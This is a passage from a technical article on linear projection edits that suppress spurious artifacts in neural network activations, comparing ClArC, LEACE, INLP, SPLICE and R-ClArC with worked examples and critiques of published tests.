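They derive the formula by looking for the smallest change that does the job. The edited vector $p$ must agree with $z$ along every artifact direction, which is the condition $V^{T}(p-z)=0$. Among all vectors that satisfy it, they choose the one closest to $a$. Any movement at right angles to the artifact directions would add distance without helping to meet the condition, so the solution has the form $p=a-V\lambda$, where $\lambda$ lists how far to move along each direction. Substituting this into the condition gives

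$$V^{T}V\lambda = V^{T}(a-z), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=(V^{T}V)^{-1}V^{T}(a-z).$$

The matrix $V^{T}V$ contains the pairwise dot products of the artifact directions. For a single direction of length 1, it equals 1, and the formula reduces to the original edit.

Applying the original edit once for each artifact works if the directions are at right angles, but otherwise each edit partly undoes the one before. For example, let $v_1=(1,0,0)$, $v_2=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and, for simplicity, $z=(0,0,0)$. A picture with $a=(5,5,7)$ should end up at $(0,0,7)$, with position zero along both directions and the third activation unchanged.

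Editing along $v_1$ first gives $(0,5,7)$. Its position along $v_2$ is 4, so the second edit subtracts $4v_2=(2.4,3.2,0)$ and gives $(-2.4,1.8,7)$. The position along $v_2$ is now zero, but the position along $v_1$ has changed from zero to $-2.4$. The head therefore receives a signal along the first artifact's direction again, now with the opposite sign.

In general, the second edit shifts the position along $v_1$ by $-(v_1\cdot v_2)$ times the offset it removes. This shift is zero for every input only if $v_1\cdot v_2=0$. The result also depends on the order of the edits, since starting with $v_2$ gives $(0,-0.6,7)$, which has the correct position along $v_1$ but not along $v_2$. Repeating the pair of edits converges to the correct result, and in this example each round leaves 36% of the previous error.

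The joint formula removes both offsets in one step. The offsets along $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 5 and 7, but subtracting $5v_1+7v_2$ would overshoot, because the two directions overlap and the overlap would be subtracted twice. Multiplying the offsets by $(V^{T}V)^{-1}$ corrects for this and gives $\lambda=(1.25, 6.25)$. The total step is then $1.25v_1+6.25v_2=(5,5,0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0,0,7)$. The inverse doesn't exist if one direction is a combination of the others, for instance when two labels describe the same artifact, but the engineer can then drop the redundant direction.

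### Suppressing without unlearning

The edit is an extra layer that applies the formula to the chosen layer's output and passes the result to the head. For one artifact, it needs only the vector $v$ and the number $v\cdot z$.

The edit leaves the network's weights unchanged and requires no training, except for the linear classifier if one is used to find $v$. Delzer and Bender included the edit in their comparison of repairs partly because it takes so little compute. Deleting the added layer restores the original network exactly.

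The downside of this convenience is that the edit only suppresses the artifact, which Anders and colleagues distinguish from unlearning it. The layers before the edit still detect the artifact, and the head would still respond to it if the signal reached it. In the two-class example, the classifier's own weights are still $(1,2)$, and only the inserted step stops the 1 from having an effect. Unlearning the artifact requires changing the network's weights, as the same team does in a related method that adds the artifact to activations during further training.

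Since its weights stay fixed, the network can't learn to make better use of valid features either. Anders and colleagues conclude that the edit won't improve how well a model generalises, and that its strength is to give a fairer estimate of how well the model does without the artifact. The first claim seems too strong. In the example, the edit corrects the answer for a class-B picture with the artifact, so a network given such pictures in use would make fewer mistakes. But the edit can't help where the network has no other evidence. In many of ImageNet's "jigsaw puzzle" pictures, the pasted puzzle pattern is the only feature that identifies the class, so suppressing it leaves the head with little evidence for the right answer.

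The edit also depends on the earlier layers staying as they are. Further training of those layers could move the artifact to a different direction, and the inserted layer would keep cancelling the old one. In their fine-tuning methods, Anders and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues both freeze every layer up to the one where they estimated $v$, so that the direction stays valid. An engineer who retrains the earlier layers has to estimate $v$ and $z$ again.

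## What happens to the network's other features?

The projection edit moves an activation vector only along $v$. If $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$, so that $u\cdot v=0$, the edited vector's position along $u$ is

$$u\cdot a' = u\cdot a-(u\cdot v)\,\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)=u\cdot a,$$

which is the original position. This is true for every picture and every $v$, including a badly estimated one, so a feature that lies entirely at right angles to $v$ comes through the edit unchanged.

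The guarantee applies only at the edited layer. In later layers, a feature can lose its effect even though the edit did not change it. Suppose a ReLU unit in the head adds the positions along $v$ and $u$ and subtracts 1. For a picture with positions 1 and 0.5, the result is 0.5, and the unit responds to small changes along $u$. If the edit lowers the position along $v$ to 0, the result is $-0.5$, so the unit outputs zero and small changes along $u$ no longer affect its output.

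Whether the useful features lie at right angles to $v$ depends on the network. Anders and colleagues assume that all of them do. If so, clean samples share one position along $v$, and the edit hardly changes them. Even a large number of features can meet this condition, because a layer with 512 activations has 511 dimensions at right angles to $v$, and the features don't have to be at right angles to each other. But ordinary training doesn't require a network to arrange its features this way.

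### How much damage an overlap does

The edit moves a picture's activations by a step of length $|v\cdot(a-z)|$. If $z$ is the mean of the clean samples, the average squared step over those samples is

$$\operatorname{mean}\,\|a'-a\|^2=\operatorname{mean}\,(v\cdot a-v\cdot z)^2=\operatorname{var}(v\cdot a).$$

When the reference point is at the clean samples' mean along $v$, the mean squared change on those samples equals their variance along $v$, which an engineer can compute before installing the edit. If the reference point's position along $v$ differs from that mean, the mean squared change increases by the square of the difference.

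The edit shrinks a single useful feature by the same rule that applies to an artifact when the cancelled direction is inaccurate. If the feature shifts activations by a vector $u$ of length 1, and the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is $c$, the edit leaves $u-cv$, which has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The feature keeps 0.8 of its length at a cosine of 0.6, and 0.9 at a cosine of 0.44, the similarity between the "sink" and "toilet" directions in the ResNet50 study.

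Cancelling the artifact's direction would do little harm to features that overlap with it only by chance. In a layer with 512 activations, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/512, so a typical cosine is about 0.04, and a feature would lose only about a thousandth of its length. The features at risk are those that the network represents similarly to the artifact.

A feature can lose much more of its influence than of its length. In a linear head with weights $w$, the response to the feature changes from $w\cdot u$ to $w\cdot u-c\,(w\cdot v)$. Suppose $u=0.6v+0.8n$, where $n$ is at right angles to $v$, and the head has a weight of 1 along both $v$ and $n$. The feature's length falls by 20%, but the head's response to it falls from 1.4 to 0.8, a loss of 43%. If the weights are instead 2 along $v$ and $-0.25$ along $n$, the response changes from 1 to $-0.2$, so the feature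 now counts weakly against a class it used to support. The damage grows with $w\cdot v$, so it tends to be worst in networks that relied most on the artifact.

### When a linear classifier can still find the artifact

Researchers who remove attributes such as gender from language models' activations have studied the same trade-off and worked out exactly when a removal succeeds against linear classifiers. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses a condition called linear guardedness. Activations linearly guard a label if no linear classifier can predict the label from them with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss (one whose graph never bends downwards), such as the loss that logistic regression minimises.

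Activations linearly guard a yes/no label, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the label from them better than a constant guess, exactly when the two groups have the same mean activation vector. Equal means are enough because the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score, and a linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's mean. If the means are equal, both groups have the same average score, and a constant guess at that score does at least as well as the classifier. If the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant guess lowers the logistic loss, so a linear classifier can beat it.

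Applying the edit to both groups changes the difference of their means, $h=\mu_1-\mu_0$, to

$$(I-vv^T)\,h = h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

This is zero only if $v$ points along $h$. Editing along the pattern direction therefore guards the artifact label on the samples used to compute that direction, while editing along a classifier direction does so only if the two directions coincide. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed the same projection for removing gender from word representations and called it mean projection.

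A linear classifier can still beat chance at predicting a linearly guarded feature. Suppose three artifact samples have positions $-1$, $-1$ and $2$ along a direction, and three clean ones have positions $1$, $1$ and $-2$. Both groups average zero, but classifying every sample with a negative position as an artifact gets four of the six right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss.

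A nonlinear head can detect the artifact even when clean and artifact pictures have the same mean activations. For example, an activation might be 0 in every clean picture and 1 or $-1$ equally often in artifact pictures, perhaps because the artifact brightens some pictures and darkens others. Both groups then have a mean of 0, but two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, which separates the groups perfectly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting a label from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

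Information left after the projection edit matters less here than it does for privacy, where an attacker can train a new classifier on the edited activations. The head was trained before the edit and stays fixed, so the remaining information may not affect its output, even if the head could in principle recover it. If the artifact shifts every picture's activations by exactly the same multiple of $v$, the edit removes the shift for any head, linear or not. The risk comes from artifacts whose effect varies from picture to picture.

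### Three edits on one example

The earlier example with two activations shows how each edit affects a useful feature. The activations are $a=q(1,0)+d(1,1)=(q+d,\,d)$, where $q$ is the artifact label and $d$ is a useful feature that varies independently of it. The classifier direction is $(1,-1)$ and the pattern direction is $(1,0)$. Ignoring constants, editing along the classifier direction gives $(d+q/2,\,d+q/2)$, and editing along the pattern direction gives $(0,d)$.

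The first edit leaves part of the artifact behind. The second removes the artifact completely, but also removes the useful feature from the first activation. Neither gives $(d,d)$, the activations that the picture would have produced without the artifact.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does give $(d,d)$. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Their general solution rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the direction associated with the label, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no label and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it simplifies to

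$$a' = a-\frac{g\cdot(a-\mu)}{g\cdot h}\,h,\qquad g=\Sigma^{-1}h,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the samples. The vector $g$ is the classifier direction that ordinary least squares would find. LEACE thus uses the classifier direction to measure how much of the artifact a picture contains, and the pattern direction to remove that amount. In the example, $g$ is proportional to $(1,-1)$, so $g\cdot a$ is proportional to $q$, and the edit subtracts $q(1,0)$.

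Such an edit is an oblique projection, because it does not move points at right angles to the line or plane where they end up. The projection edit is an orthogonal projection, which moves each point to the nearest place with the required position along $v$. A smaller change may be possible, because linear guardedness only requires the edit to cancel $h$. LEACE uses the freedom to choose where the points land to restore as much of the original activations as it can.

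The table compares the three edits when $q$ and $d$ are each 0 or 1 equally often. The constants keep the average activation vector unchanged. The last column shows the output of a head that depends only on the first activation, again without constants.

| Edit | Activations afterwards | Mean squared change | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(q+d,\ d)$ | 0 | $q+d$ |
| Along the classifier direction | $(d+q/2,\ d+q/2)$ | 1/8 | $d+q/2$ |
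| Along the pattern direction | $(0,\ d)$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| LEACE | $(d,\ d)$ | 1/4 | $d$ |

Editing along the classifier direction changes the activations least, but only because it leaves some of the spurious feature in place. Editing along the pattern direction makes this head useless. LEACE can repair the first activation because the second determines $d$ exactly. In a real layer, with noise and many features, the repair would be partial.

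Belrose and colleagues compared the two kinds of projection on language models by removing part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer. In LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection, the many-label version of editing along the pattern direction. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the increases came from which directions the edits removed, not how many.

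Some of the increase is legitimate, since a language model needs part-of-speech information. The gap between the two projections probably exaggerates the benefit of the oblique one, because the orthogonal version also lacked the constant term that keeps the average activation unchanged. However, LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen activation vectors, and in some layers they grew until the model produced invalid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector.

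### Repeating the edit along classifier directions

An older method, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues named iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020), still uses classifier directions but repeats the edit to remove what earlier rounds leave behind. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted label, then projects the activations so that the classifier's weights no longer have any effect. The next round trains a new classifier on the result, and the procedure stops when no new classifier does better than guessing. For a yes/no label, each round is a projection edit along a new classifier direction, with $z=0$.

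On the two-activation example, INLP removes the useful feature along with the artifact. The first round leaves $(d+q/2,\,d+q/2)$. All the points lie on the line through $(1,1)$, and a threshold on that line still gets $q$ right for three of the four kinds of picture. The second classifier's weights therefore point along $(1,1)$, and projecting out that direction turns every picture into $(0,0)$.

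Real activations have far more dimensions to spare. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removal on GloVe, a set of word vectors, to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small ReLU network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%.

Most of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed other words less, as randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on one test of gender bias, though they doubt that it removes subtler forms of bias. Belrose and colleagues report a larger difference for parts of speech in BERT, a language model from 2018. LEACE hid the part-of-speech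 labels by removing 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 without fully hiding them.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that the problem begins with the first classifier. They take the most favourable case, in which the artifact and the useful features occupy separate activations and the artifact's activations alone separate the two groups perfectly. They prove that even then, a classifier trained for the widest possible gap between the groups puts weight on useful features whenever those features also separate the samples nearest to the boundary.

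Four samples are enough to show this. Let the first number be the artifact's position and the second a useful feature. The artifact samples are $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and the clean ones are $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. Weights of $(1,0)$, which use only the first number, separate the two groups, and the nearest samples are at distance 1 from the boundary. Tilting the weights to $(1,1)$ puts all four samples at distance 1.41, so training for the widest gap produces the tilted weights even though they are no more accurate.

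Editing along this direction changes the useful feature from $m$ to $(m-p)/2$, where $p$ is the artifact's position. A head that depended only on $m$, and so ignored the artifact, now depends on the artifact as much as on the useful feature. The edit has created the fault that it was supposed to repair. The SVM that Anders and colleagues use is a more tolerant version of the same classifier, so their edit carries this risk too. The difference of means is $(4,0)$ here, which is the correct direction, because the useful feature averages out within each group. (When it doesn't, the pattern direction tilts as well.)

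Kumar and colleagues also prove that further rounds of INLP keep shrinking the activation vectors, and that enough rounds can reduce them to zero. To test this, they trained text classifiers only on examples with a single value of the unwanted label, so the classifiers couldn't learn to rely on it. They then applied INLP while keeping the head fixed. A good removal method should have had almost no effect on these classifiers.

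When words like "no" and "never" were the unwanted feature in a classifier that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, removal reduced the classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing, unless contradiction and the presence of these words were unrelated in the data used for the removal. Accuracy fell below 60% in two tasks with Twitter posts, where the unwanted features were the writer's gender and race. In a fourth, artificial task, the useful features disappeared faster when the wanted and unwanted labels were more strongly associated.

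Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In the artificial task, where the unwanted feature was sentence length and the labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at the seventh round. By then, changing the sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25%, more than it had before the removal. The projection edit uses only one round, so it avoids the eventual collapse, but the mixing occurs in the first round. An engineer could run the same check on the projection edit by applying it to a network known to ignore the artifact and seeing whether the network starts to respond to the artifact.

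### Preserving what the task needs

LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations as a whole, but a small change can still hit something that the head needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a requirement that protects the task. Let $y$ be the label that the network should predict, and let $c=\operatorname{cov}(a,y)$ describe how each activation varies with it. They look for a matrix $P$ with

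$$P\,h=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,c=c.$$

The first condition removes each activation's covariance with the artifact label, and the second preserves its covariance with the task label. Both can hold as long as $h$ and $c$ don't point along the same line. The method, called SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers), uses the matrix that changes the activations least among those that satisfy both conditions.

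If the task label in our example is $d$, then $c$ points along $(1,1)$, and the method gives $(d,d)$, as LEACE does. The two methods give different results when the artifact and the task label are associated, as they usually are when a network has learned the artifact.

Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that cancel the same directions lead to the same predictions if one then retrains a linear head without penalizing large weights. In the example, $(0,d)$ and $(d,d)$ contain the same information, and retraining can adjust the head's weights to either. The projection edit keeps the head fixed, so its weights can't adjust to the choice of projection.

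The tests with fixed heads used language models. Each profession in the test sentences had a factual score for how strongly its name implies a man, as "waiter" does, and a stereotype score for how strongly stereotype associates it with men. Holstege and colleagues removed the stereotype score from the last layer and tried to preserve the factual one. Before any edit, one extra unit of factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" in Llama 2 7B by 15.7. The factor was 5.9 after an orthogonal projection, 12.1 after LEACE, and 24.3 after their own method. All three edits reduced the factor for the stereotype score from 3.6 to between 0.79 and 0.85.

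The result is better than losing the factual signal, but 24.3 is further from the original 15.7 than LEACE's 12.1 is. Preserving a covariance doesn't preserve the network's behaviour, and this edit made the model respond more strongly to facts than before. In Llama 3 8B, the method reduced the factual signal from 19.0 to 13.4, while LEACE reduced it to 7.7. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort the activations and sometimes fails in middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it should beat LEACE. The failures in middle layers are a serious limitation here because engineers often apply the projection edit to a middle layer.

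### When the artifact and the class go together

By definition, an artifact accompanies a class, so artifact samples also tend to contain the valid features of that class. Suppose the useful feature $d$ is larger by $\beta$ on average in artifact samples. If a linear edit turns the artifact's shift into $e$ and the useful feature's shift into $f$, the difference of means after the edit is $e+\beta f$. Linear guardedness requires this to be zero, so

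$$e=-\beta f.$$

If $\beta$ isn't zero, the edit can remove the artifact's shift ($e=0$) only by also removing the useful feature ($f=0$). An edit that keeps the useful feature reverses the direction of that shift, so the artifact becomes evidence against the class.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this conflict in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When a task label and an unwanted label are associated, activations that keep a linear signal for the task can't be linearly guarded against the unwanted label both over the whole dataset and within each task class. They applied LEACE to four image networks and 85 pairs of labels from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. In all four networks, classifiers could still detect the unwanted label among pictures with the same task label.

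A repair requires guardedness only within each class. If tagged pictures are mostly horses, the output of a network that recognises horses perfectly will still correlate with the tag, which is harmless. The fault to repair is that the network treats tagged and untagged pictures of the same thing differently. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this in 2020 and recommended training each round's classifier on examples from a single class. Estimating $v$ within one class, as Anders and colleagues do, follows the same logic. It makes $\beta$ smaller, but the resulting guarantee covers only that class.

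He and colleagues extend LEACE by removing, within every class at once, the difference in means between examples with and without the unwanted label. They tested it on detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the unwanted label was the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost through ordinary LEACE, and the tube remained about as hard to detect within each diagnosis. However, the method requires examples with and without the artifact in every class, so it can't be applied to the ISIC skin images, where no malignant lesion has a patch.

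Looking within a class doesn't help when $d=q$ in every picture, as with the blue stole and the rounded corners, because the activations are then $q(2,1)$. Some edit removes the artifact and keeps the useful feature, but the data give no way to tell it from an edit that does the opposite, since the combined shift $(2,1)$ can be split into two shifts in infinitely many ways.

Removing the combined shift with the projection edit changes the artifact's own shift from $(1,0)$ to $(0.2,-0.4)$ and the useful feature's shift from $(1,1)$ to $(-0.2,0.4)$. These new shifts cancel when the artifact and the useful feature appear together, so the edit looks perfect on the available pictures. In a picture that has only one of them, its shift remains. LEACE and SPLICE can't avoid this because they also start from the difference of means.

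A feature can also be an artifact for one class and valid evidence for another. For example, a network that classifies skin pictures might also have a "bandage" class. A plaster is strong evidence for that class, but a bad reason to call a lesion benign. The network computes both classes' scores from the same edited activations, so a single linear edit can't cancel the plaster's shift for one class and keep it for the other. That would require an edit that depends on the picture.

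## Did the projection edit work in its original tests?

Anders and colleagues tested the projection edit on coloured digits, ImageNet photographs, skin lesions and faces. For ImageNet they used VGG16, which was already an old design when their paper appeared in *Information Fusion* in 2022. They tested fine-tuning separately. In the clearest ImageNet result, the edit almost completely repaired the measured fault, but much of that success was due to how they had created the fault.

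### Coloured digits

The simplest test used MNIST with 20% of one digit's pictures coloured. Anders and colleagues tried the edit at two layers and evaluated the network on three versions of the test set, with 0%, 50% and 100% of the pictures coloured.

The uncoloured set shows whether the edit reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the fully coloured set shows how much the network still relies on the colour. Suppose a network classifies every uncoloured digit correctly but labels every coloured digit a 3. It would score 100% on the uncoloured set and, because about a tenth of the digits are threes, about 10% on the fully coloured set. It would score about 55% on the half-coloured set. If the coloured half is chosen at random, any fixed network's score on the half-coloured set will be about midway between its other two scores, so that set adds little information.

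This is a fairly demanding test because the colour is in the pictures themselves. The edit has to cancel the change that colour causes in the activations, and that change differs from digit to digit. At the input layer, for example, turning white strokes red removes green and blue light wherever there is a stroke. Suppose one digit has strokes on pixels 1 and 2, and another on pixels 2 and 3. Their green values shift by $(-1,-1,0)$ and $(0,-1,-1)$. The cosine between these shifts is 0.5, so cancelling the direction of the first shift would leave 87% of the second's length. The edit can work better at a later layer if some of the activations there respond to red strokes of any shape.

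As a control, Anders and colleagues cancelled a random direction instead of the artifact direction, and accuracy fell. This rules out the possibility that cancelling any direction would repair the network. But the drop is surprising, because a random direction in a large layer barely overlaps with any feature. Part of the reason may be that networks for MNIST tend to be small.

A stricter control would cancel the direction of a real but irrelevant feature, such as stroke thickness. That would show whether the improvement comes from removing colour in particular, or whether cancelling any feature the network represents strongly would change its answers similarly.

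### The mannequin's head

For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues used 100 classes and placed the edit at layers 0, 4 and 10 of VGG16, where layer 0 is the input. One of the artifacts was the mannequin's head that appears in many pictures of the class "stole" (a kind of shawl). They poisoned the test data with this artifact and recorded the average normalised score of each picture's true class, along with the average score of "stole". At layer 4 they found:

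| Test data and network | True class | "Stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, original network | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Poisoned data, original network | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Poisoned data, edited network | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The poisoning lowered the true class's score by 0.43, and the edit restored 0.39 of that. The edit also returned the score for "stole" to its original value. On unpoisoned data, it changed the mean scores by at most 0.03. (The two scores in the first row add up to slightly more than 1, so they probably aren't probabilities.)

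Taken at face value, the result is excellent. The edit removes nearly all of the artifact's influence and barely reduces performance on ordinary pictures.

### Why the recovery is nearly built in

In much of the testing, however, Anders and colleagues didn't put the artifact into the pictures. They poisoned the activations by adding the same vector $v$ that the edit removes. If the poisoning adds $s$ units of $v$ at the edited layer, the edit turns the result into

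$$a+sv-v\,\big(v\cdot(a+sv-z)\big)=a-v\,\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big),$$

because $v\cdot v=1$ and the two terms containing $s$ cancel. The right-hand side is what the edit produces from the unpoisoned activations. The head therefore gives the same answer whether or not anyone poisoned the picture.

For example, with $v=(0.6,0.8)$ and $z=(1,2)$ as before, the edit moves the clean activations $(2,1)$ to $(2.12,1.16)$. If we first add $10v$, the activations become $(8,9)$ and their offset is 9.8. Subtracting $9.8v$ gives $(2.12,1.16)$ again.

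By this calculation, the edit will appear to repair the damage whenever adding $v$ changes the scores, even if $v$ doesn't represent a mannequin's head. The direction $v$ could be random, or it could represent a feature that the network needs.

The scores in the table fit this account. If poisoned and unpoisoned pictures give identical activations after the edit, then 0.87 is also the edited network's score on ordinary pictures. That is 0.04 below the original 0.91, while Anders and colleagues report a drop of at most 0.03 on unpoisoned data. Rounding could explain the difference. The third row may therefore repeat the test on unpoisoned data instead of providing separate evidence that the edit removes a real mannequin's head.

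The second row is more informative because the algebra doesn't guarantee its result. Adding $v$ raised the score of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53, which shows that the head uses this direction as evidence for the class. But a direction that represented the stole itself would probably raise the score too.

A better test would paste mannequin heads into photographs of other classes. The head would shift each picture's activations differently, and the edit would succeed only to the extent that $v$ matched those shifts. Pasting in a head well is harder than pasting in a watermark, because the head has to fit the pose and lighting and may cover the object the network is supposed to recognise.

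### How much the small change on ordinary pictures proves

The result on unpoisoned data is better evidence because it doesn't depend on adding $v$. If most useful features overlapped strongly with the artifact direction, cancelling that direction should have disturbed many of the 100 classes.

If the edit raises one picture's score by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the mean score stays the same even though the second picture may now be misclassified. The choice of reference point makes such cancellation likely for some pictures, but it is guaranteed to be exact only for a linear head and the clean samples used to compute $z$. The share of pictures whose predicted class changed would have been a more useful measure than the mean.

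Later results on skin lesions suggest the concern is justified. Bareeva and colleagues found that clean samples vary considerably along the artifact direction, and that cancelling three artifact directions at once lowered VGG16's accuracy on clean pictures from 79.5% to 63.8%. When they pasted light reflections into the test pictures, the plain edit improved accuracy in only one of three networks. These figures don't contradict the ImageNet result, since cancelling three directions removes more than cancelling one, but they show that we can't assume it is typical.

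### Skin lesions and faces

The other two datasets are closer to real uses. In ISIC 2019, the artifact was the band-aid. Adding its direction at the tenth layer had sharply raised the probability of the benign class, and cancelling that direction undoes the increase for the reason given above.

The dataset has no images of a malignant lesion with a band-aid next to it, which is the important case for a doctor. Pasting band-aids beside malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, comes much closer to this case than adding a vector. Testing the edit on such images would also show whether cancelling the band-aid direction restores the network's ability to flag the lesion or only makes it less confident that the lesion is benign.

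Adience allows a more natural test, with unaltered pictures, because a few of the women in it wear shirt collars, the artifact of the men's class. One can check whether a network that predicts gender classifies these women better after the edit. But $v$ is likely to be least accurate for them because it came from male faces, so the edit may remove less of the collar's effect for the people it most needs to help.

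The original tests also focus on a favourable case, where the artifact occurs in one class and rarely or never in the others. Delzer and Bender point out that the faulty and correct decision boundaries then classify pictures without the artifact in the same way. It is therefore enough to move every picture to an artifact-free position, with no further training of the head. If the artifact occurs in several classes in different proportions, the two boundaries can also classify clean pictures differently, which the edit alone can't correct.

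### Simple artifacts early, complex artifacts late

Anders and colleagues conclude that simple artifacts are best removed in early layers and complex ones in later layers. This makes sense because the edit works best in a layer where the artifact causes the same shift in every picture, and which layer that is depends on the artifact.

Suppose an object can appear on the left or right of a picture, and an early layer has one activation for each side. The object then shifts the activations by $(1,0)$ in some pictures and by $(0,1)$ in others. If both sides are equally common, the difference of means points along $(1,1)$. Cancelling that direction turns the shift $(1,0)$ into $(0.5,-0.5)$, which is 71% as long. With 16 equally common positions instead of two, 97% of the length would remain.

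A later layer might add the two activations. The object then raises the sum by 1 wherever it appears, so the edit can remove the shift exactly. Changes in pose and lighting cause the same difficulty as changes in position, but later layers are more likely to have activations that respond to a head in any pose.

A watermark that always looks the same and sits in the same corner shifts the activations in an early layer by nearly the same amount in every picture. Further layers can make the shift depend on the rest of the picture. Suppose the watermark adds 1 to the input of a ReLU unit. If the rest of the picture contributes 2, the unit's output rises by 1. If it contributes $-0.5$, the output rises by only 0.5, and if it contributes $-3$, the output stays at zero.

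This is a useful guide to where to start, but it doesn't identify the best layer for a particular artifact. Delzer and Bender call the choice of layer crucial and warn that finding a good one may take extensive tuning. The poisoned scores don't show which layer is best, because adding and removing the same vector works at every layer. For the mannequin's head, for example, the scores recovered almost completely at layer 4, but the heatmap from layer 10 showed the head most clearly.

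Even at the input layer, where the band-aid direction was useless, an edit would have perfectly reversed the effect of adding it.

### What the heatmaps add

Heatmaps can provide some of the evidence that the poisoned scores lack, because they can be drawn for pictures that really contain the artifact. If the relevance on a real mannequin's head drops after the edit, then $v$ must overlap with the network's representation of that head. Heatmaps also show whether the edit removed relevance from anything else.

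A heatmap divides relevance among the parts of a picture, so the artifact's share can fall because another region now supports the class more strongly. A few convincing examples also don't show how often the edit succeeds. Heatmaps are most useful for discovering what a direction contains, and they work best alongside a test that counts the network's errors on pictures with a pasted artifact.

The rounded corners always appeared with the same blue stole, so the edit affected both. The blue stole is a valid reason to predict "stole", so cancelling this direction removed valid evidence along with the spurious evidence. Scores on data poisoned with the same vector would not have revealed the mistake, because they would have recovered just as well.

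## Can the damage be limited by editing selectively or by fine-tuning?

The projection edit changes every picture's activations, so if useful features overlap with the artifact direction $v$, it can damage answers that needed no repair. Two remedies also use $v$. One applies the edit only to pictures that meet a condition. The other trains the head until it stops responding to $v$, without editing the activations.

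### Running the network twice

Bareeva and colleagues call the first remedy reactive correction, or R-ClArC. It handles each picture in four steps:

1. Run the picture through the network, and keep its activation vector $a$ and the predicted class.
2. Test a condition for each known artifact, and list the artifacts that meet it.
3. If the list is empty, keep the original answer.
4. Otherwise, apply the projection edit to $a$ for the listed artifacts only, and run the head again.

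The second run starts at the edited layer, so it takes less computation than a full pass through the network. The reference point also depends on the list, because it is the mean of the samples that contain none of the listed artifacts.

The team tested two conditions for applying the edit. The class condition holds when the network predicts a class that the artifact accompanied in the training data. The artifact condition holds when a linear SVM detects the artifact in the activations. They also tried requiring both. They suggest that a hospital could use a stricter condition, such as a doctor's judgement after seeing a heatmap, but did not test this.

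The class condition can avoid the problem with the plaster and the "bandage" class. The network can keep its answer when it predicts "bandage" and rerun the head with the direction cancelled when it predicts "benign". Bareeva and colleagues give a similar example with horses. A network may treat the striped poles of a jumping course as evidence for "horse", and cancelling their direction can also weaken the network's response to the stripes that identify a zebra. The class condition prevents this by skipping the edit when the network already predicts "zebra".

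The artifact condition uses the SVM to decide whether to edit and the pattern direction to determine the edit, which is what each kind of direction does best.

### How well the directions fit, and what they overlap with

The team made two new datasets of synthetic birds, called FunnyBirds, for their tests. In the first, which has two classes, they placed a green box beside a third of the class-0 training birds and relabelled those birds as class 1, which makes the box a backdoor rather than an ordinary artifact. The second dataset has ten classes, and half of the class-0 birds appear with one to ten objects that no other class has. To encourage the network to learn these objects, the team made class 0 differ from three other classes only in the beak.

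The third dataset was ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 skin images in eight classes. Its artifacts were band-aids, which appear with benign moles, light reflections, which appear with another benign class, and skin markers, which appear with both. The edit was applied after the last convolutional layer of VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

The team pasted each artifact onto about a thousand clean pictures and estimated the direction from the resulting pairs. For comparison, they estimated it in the usual way, from pictures already in the dataset. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each direction and the change that pasting the artifact caused.

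| Artifact and network | Pattern, from pairs | Classifier, from pairs | Pattern, from dataset | Classifier, from dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box, ResNet18 | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Reflection, ResNet18 | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| Reflection, VGG16 | 0.919 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.430 |
| Reflection, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| Band-aid, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |

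At a cosine of 0.824, the edit leaves about 57% of the green box's shift in place. Cancelling the classifier direction, at a cosine of 0.101, would have left more than 99%.

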